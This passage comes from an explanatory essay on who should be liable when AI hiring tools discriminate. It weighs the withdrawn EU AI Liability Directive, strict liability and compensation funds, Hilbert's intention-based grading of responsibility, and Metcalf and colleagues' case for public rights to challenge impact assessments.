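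The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would also have helped her. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of the harm it meant to address. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it foresaw no agreement. The applicant can still use EU equality law, which requires an employer to disprove discrimination, but only after she has found and established facts that suggest it.

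### Can a rule about who pays replace tracing?

Some legal scholars would avoid much of this tracing. According to the legal scholarship website Jotwell's review of Cobbe and colleagues' article, the "many hands" problem has already led to arguments for strict liability or enterprise liability. Under either, a business would pay for harm from its activities even if no one proved it was careless. Lawmakers could also require insurance so that there is money to cover the harm.

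Under this approach, a victim doesn't have to understand a model or find out who configured it, and she may get paid sooner. The business that pays has a reason to look for the cause, and it can investigate its own system more easily than she can.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes existing schemes that could serve as models. A US tax on every vaccine dose pays for a compensation fund. About 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't find that a vaccine caused the injury. Nuclear operators contribute to a common insurance fund. Under the US "superfund" law on polluted sites, companies that contributed to the pollution must pay for the clean-up, and it is up to them to show that they owe less. Hilbert presents pooled compensation as an addition to fault-based liability.

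Whether a fund encourages companies to fix their products depends on how it raises the money. Suppose ten vendors of hiring tools pay equal amounts into a fund that pays out $1 million a year, and one vendor's tool causes all of the harm. That vendor pays $100,000 a year. If a repair would cost $300,000 a year, the vendor saves money by leaving the tool alone, even though the repair would prevent $1 million of harm. Charging each vendor for the harm its own tool causes would give this vendor a financial reason to make the repair, but the fund would then have to trace harms to tools. Other vendors also wouldn't learn what to change from the payment alone.

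Strict liability is harder to apply to discrimination than to car crashes. An injury from a crash is plain to see, but a rejection isn't in itself an injury, because an employer with 600 applicants and 260 interview slots has to reject 340 people. A strict rule would need a way to decide which rejections count as injuries. That means comparing groups and judging the employer's reasons for its cut-off, which is much of the work that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

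Funds could help more with harms spread across many people, such as the 40 places that group B's 140 rejected applicants lost between them. Hilbert cites a scheme for radiation exposure that pays if the exposure is at least as likely as not to have caused the illness. Each of the 140 applicants has only about a 29% chance of having lost a place, so all of them would fail even that generous test. A fund that valued each lost place at $7,000 could divide $280,000 equally and pay each applicant $2,000. It would still need an output audit to establish that 40 places were lost, and the payments wouldn't make the employer lower its cut-off.

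### Grading responsibility by intention

Hilbert's main proposal keeps the tracing but organises it around human intentions. People choose what a machine-learning system optimises, what data it learns from, where a company uses it, what instructions it receives and whether to monitor it afterwards. Hilbert argues that courts should assess each party's responsibility by how specific its intentions about the output were, and by what it knew or should have known.

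He illustrates this with dice. Someone who makes a die that can land on only one face knows the result in advance. The maker of a fair die chooses the range of results but not any particular roll, so responsibility for a harmful roll depends on how foreseeable it was. A language model is like a die with very many faces. Its developer chose the process that made some sentences more likely than others, but didn't choose any particular sentence.

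A court would ask whether it can attribute a choice to a party, whether that choice foreseeably caused the harm, and what share the party should bear. In the résumé example, the head of recruitment made the most specific choice, and the developer would come next. The two companies' decision records suggested the same order. The model company and the data supplier sold products for general use, so their shares would depend mostly on what they should have foreseen.

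The approach gives a plausible ranking here, but a specific intention doesn't always have a large effect. If dozens of vendors built hiring tools on the same language model, the model's 5-point penalty could affect far more people than one employer's cut-off, even though the model company intended nothing about hiring.

Developers could also benefit from not testing their systems, because one that measures the career-gap penalty and warns its customers leaves clear evidence of what it knew. Hilbert's "should have known" standard addresses this only if courts can say which tests a careful company would have run. He would also presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable type of harm, so the company would have to show it took adequate care.

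Hilbert assumes that investigators can connect each choice to an identifiable person or company. Cobbe and colleagues are less optimistic, because the companies in a chain may be hard to identify and can change from one use to the next. Hilbert also says that a court held a company liable in *Mobley*, but Lin had only allowed the claims to continue.

### Who can demand a change

All these rules depend on somebody being able to use the evidence. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, argue that documents don't create accountability unless affected people have a formal way to demand changes to a system. They add the public to the actor and forum in Bovens's model, and say the public must be able to hold the forum to account as well. They also argue that a regulator that relies on companies to oversee themselves tends to adopt the companies' priorities.

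They also point out that developers write most of the documentation and can choose what to leave out. A company can be liable for ignoring a danger it knew about, which gives it a reason not to look for dangers. Metcalf and colleagues compare this with the tobacco companies, which knew about the health risks of smoking, hid what they knew and paid for misleading research.

Even a successful lawsuit may not correct the source of a problem. Robert Williams sued after Detroit police wrongly arrested him in a case involving facial recognition, and he could demand changes because he had been injured himself. But according to Metcalf and colleagues, US law provides no way to have a court reject the biased training data behind such a system.

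They prefer something closer to environmental impact assessments, which the public can challenge in court if they think an assessment is inadequate. Suppose the résumé developer had to submit an assessment to a regulator, which approved it even though it didn't mention career gaps. An organisation of carers could ask a court to send the assessment back, without first finding a member who could prove that she had missed out on a job because of the tool.

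This would also help when a regulator is reluctant to act. New York City's DCWP declined to fully investigate all the possible violations of the hiring law that the Comptroller had found. A right to challenge that decision could have forced the agency to justify it.

Companies might write longer assessments to survive a court challenge without changing their systems, much as employers adopted anti-discrimination policies that courts accepted too readily. A court could reduce this risk by asking what the company changed after finding a problem. But legislators would first have to give people the right to bring such challenges, because US courts often don't recognise harms from algorithms as injuries, as Metcalf and colleagues show.
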